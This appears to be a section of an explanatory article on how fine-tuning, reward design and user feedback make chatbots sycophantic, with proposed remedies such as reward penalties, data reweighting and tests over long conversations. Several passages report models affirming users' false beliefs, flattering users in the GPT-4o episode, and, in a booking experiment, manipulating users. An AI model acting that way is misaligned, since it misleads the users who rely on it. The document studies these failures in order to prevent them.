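A model's behaviour at the end of pre-training was a poor guide to which questions it would yield on after release. For most models that developers first fine-tuned on example replies, much of the pattern appeared by the end of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. User feedback would usually enter at that stage, and it could make a chatbot more likely to yield on grandiose theories, for example, while barely changing its average sycophancy score.

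Huang and Cai's study can't establish whether feedback has changed a chatbot's trained persona. They can identify when a pattern appears, but the data, training method and amount of training often change at the same time. They also tested only 240 moral stories and 240 factual claims, with no long conversations.

### Training a chatbot to be warm

A developer can make a chatbot more sycophantic without rewarding agreement. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The training set had only 3,667 pairs of messages, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*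 (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about medicine, general knowledge and common falsehoods. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm such beliefs. The gap also widened when the user expressed sadness, but it narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot or deference to it.

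General damage from fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, and the cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models did about as well as before on mathematics and were just as likely to refuse harmful requests. Only the smallest scored lower on a test of general knowledge.

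This training didn't involve users, so it doesn't demonstrate user reinforcement, but it does suggest how approval could have unintended effects. People might click thumbs-up because a reply is kind, and a model trained on those clicks might also become more willing to accept their mistakes. This trade-off isn't inevitable. In the FIGS tests, one system prompt made Gemini 3.8 Flash much less sycophantic without making it colder.

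Automated judges can produce a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then used judges with these instructions to train a small Llama model.

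They did this for 20 qualities, each time comparing a judge that rewarded the quality with one that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users in 39.9% of cases when the judge rewarded the quality and 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%, so rewarding these qualities raised it by only about two points, even though the researchers had picked qualities that were likely to encourage sycophancy. When 20 qualities were chosen at random, rewarding some raised the rate and rewarding others lowered it.

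### Designing a better reward

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example above, agreeing replies receive 0.35 more reward than correcting ones, so subtracting 0.35 from the reward for agreeing would keep the rate of agreement at 20%.

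Knowing when to apply the penalty is difficult because a developer has to detect both that a reply agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. Detecting a mistake is fairly easy for a false date, but much harder for a new theory the user has developed over hundreds of messages. Penalising all agreement would train the model to contradict people who are right.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon find irritating. It could fail in a delusional spiral, because the user may be delighted for weeks. Allan Brooks, for example, might have reported being very satisfied during his second week. To catch such cases, OpenAI would have to measure satisfaction after users reconsider, which some never do.

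Developers can also read the instructions they give to automated judges. A rule that rewards avoiding corrections is easy to spot in writing and easy to remove.

### Filtering the training data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, then reweighting it so that choices favouring agreement aren't concentrated where users need correction. They didn't train a model on such data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But the large differences between their three collections suggest that it matters whose choices a developer uses and what question it asks them.

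The goblin and simulated-user cases suggest that filters are more likely to work when the unwanted behavior is easy to detect. A program can find every reply that contains the word "goblin", but unjustified agreement is harder to find because the same sentence may be right for one user and harmful for another. The filter in the booking experiment removed obvious lies but left the subtler manipulation in place.

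OpenAI removed the goblin reward after GPT-5.5 had begun training, so that model still inherited the habit. When developers train several generations in overlapping periods, a correction may come too late for the next one.

### Testing over many turns

Better tests could catch problems that the reward and the filters miss. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. These changes address the mistake it made in April 2025, but they won't be enough if the tests cover only typical users and short questions.

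Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the same kinds of conversation used in training, since general tests may not include the cues that trigger harmful behaviour. Huang and Cai used earlier versions of Tülu-3 70B to predict the fifth of questions on which the released model would be most likely to yield under pressure. When they used the version from the preceding stage of training, 90% of their selections were correct, compared with 50% when they used a different model built on the same base. A company that keeps earlier versions of its model could use them to decide which subjects to examine first.

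To find out whether an update affects drift, a company could replay the same long conversations to the old and new models. If r(N) is the share of replies that endorse the user's false belief after N earlier messages, the change in drift is

[r_new(N) − r_new(0)] − [r_old(N) − r_old(0)]

Suppose the old model endorses the belief in 10% of replies at the start of a conversation and 30% after 200 messages. One update might raise these rates to 25% and 45%, making the model more sycophantic throughout without increasing its drift. Another might leave the starting rate at 10% but raise the later rate to 60%. A test with single messages would detect the first update but miss the second, which does more harm in a long conversation.
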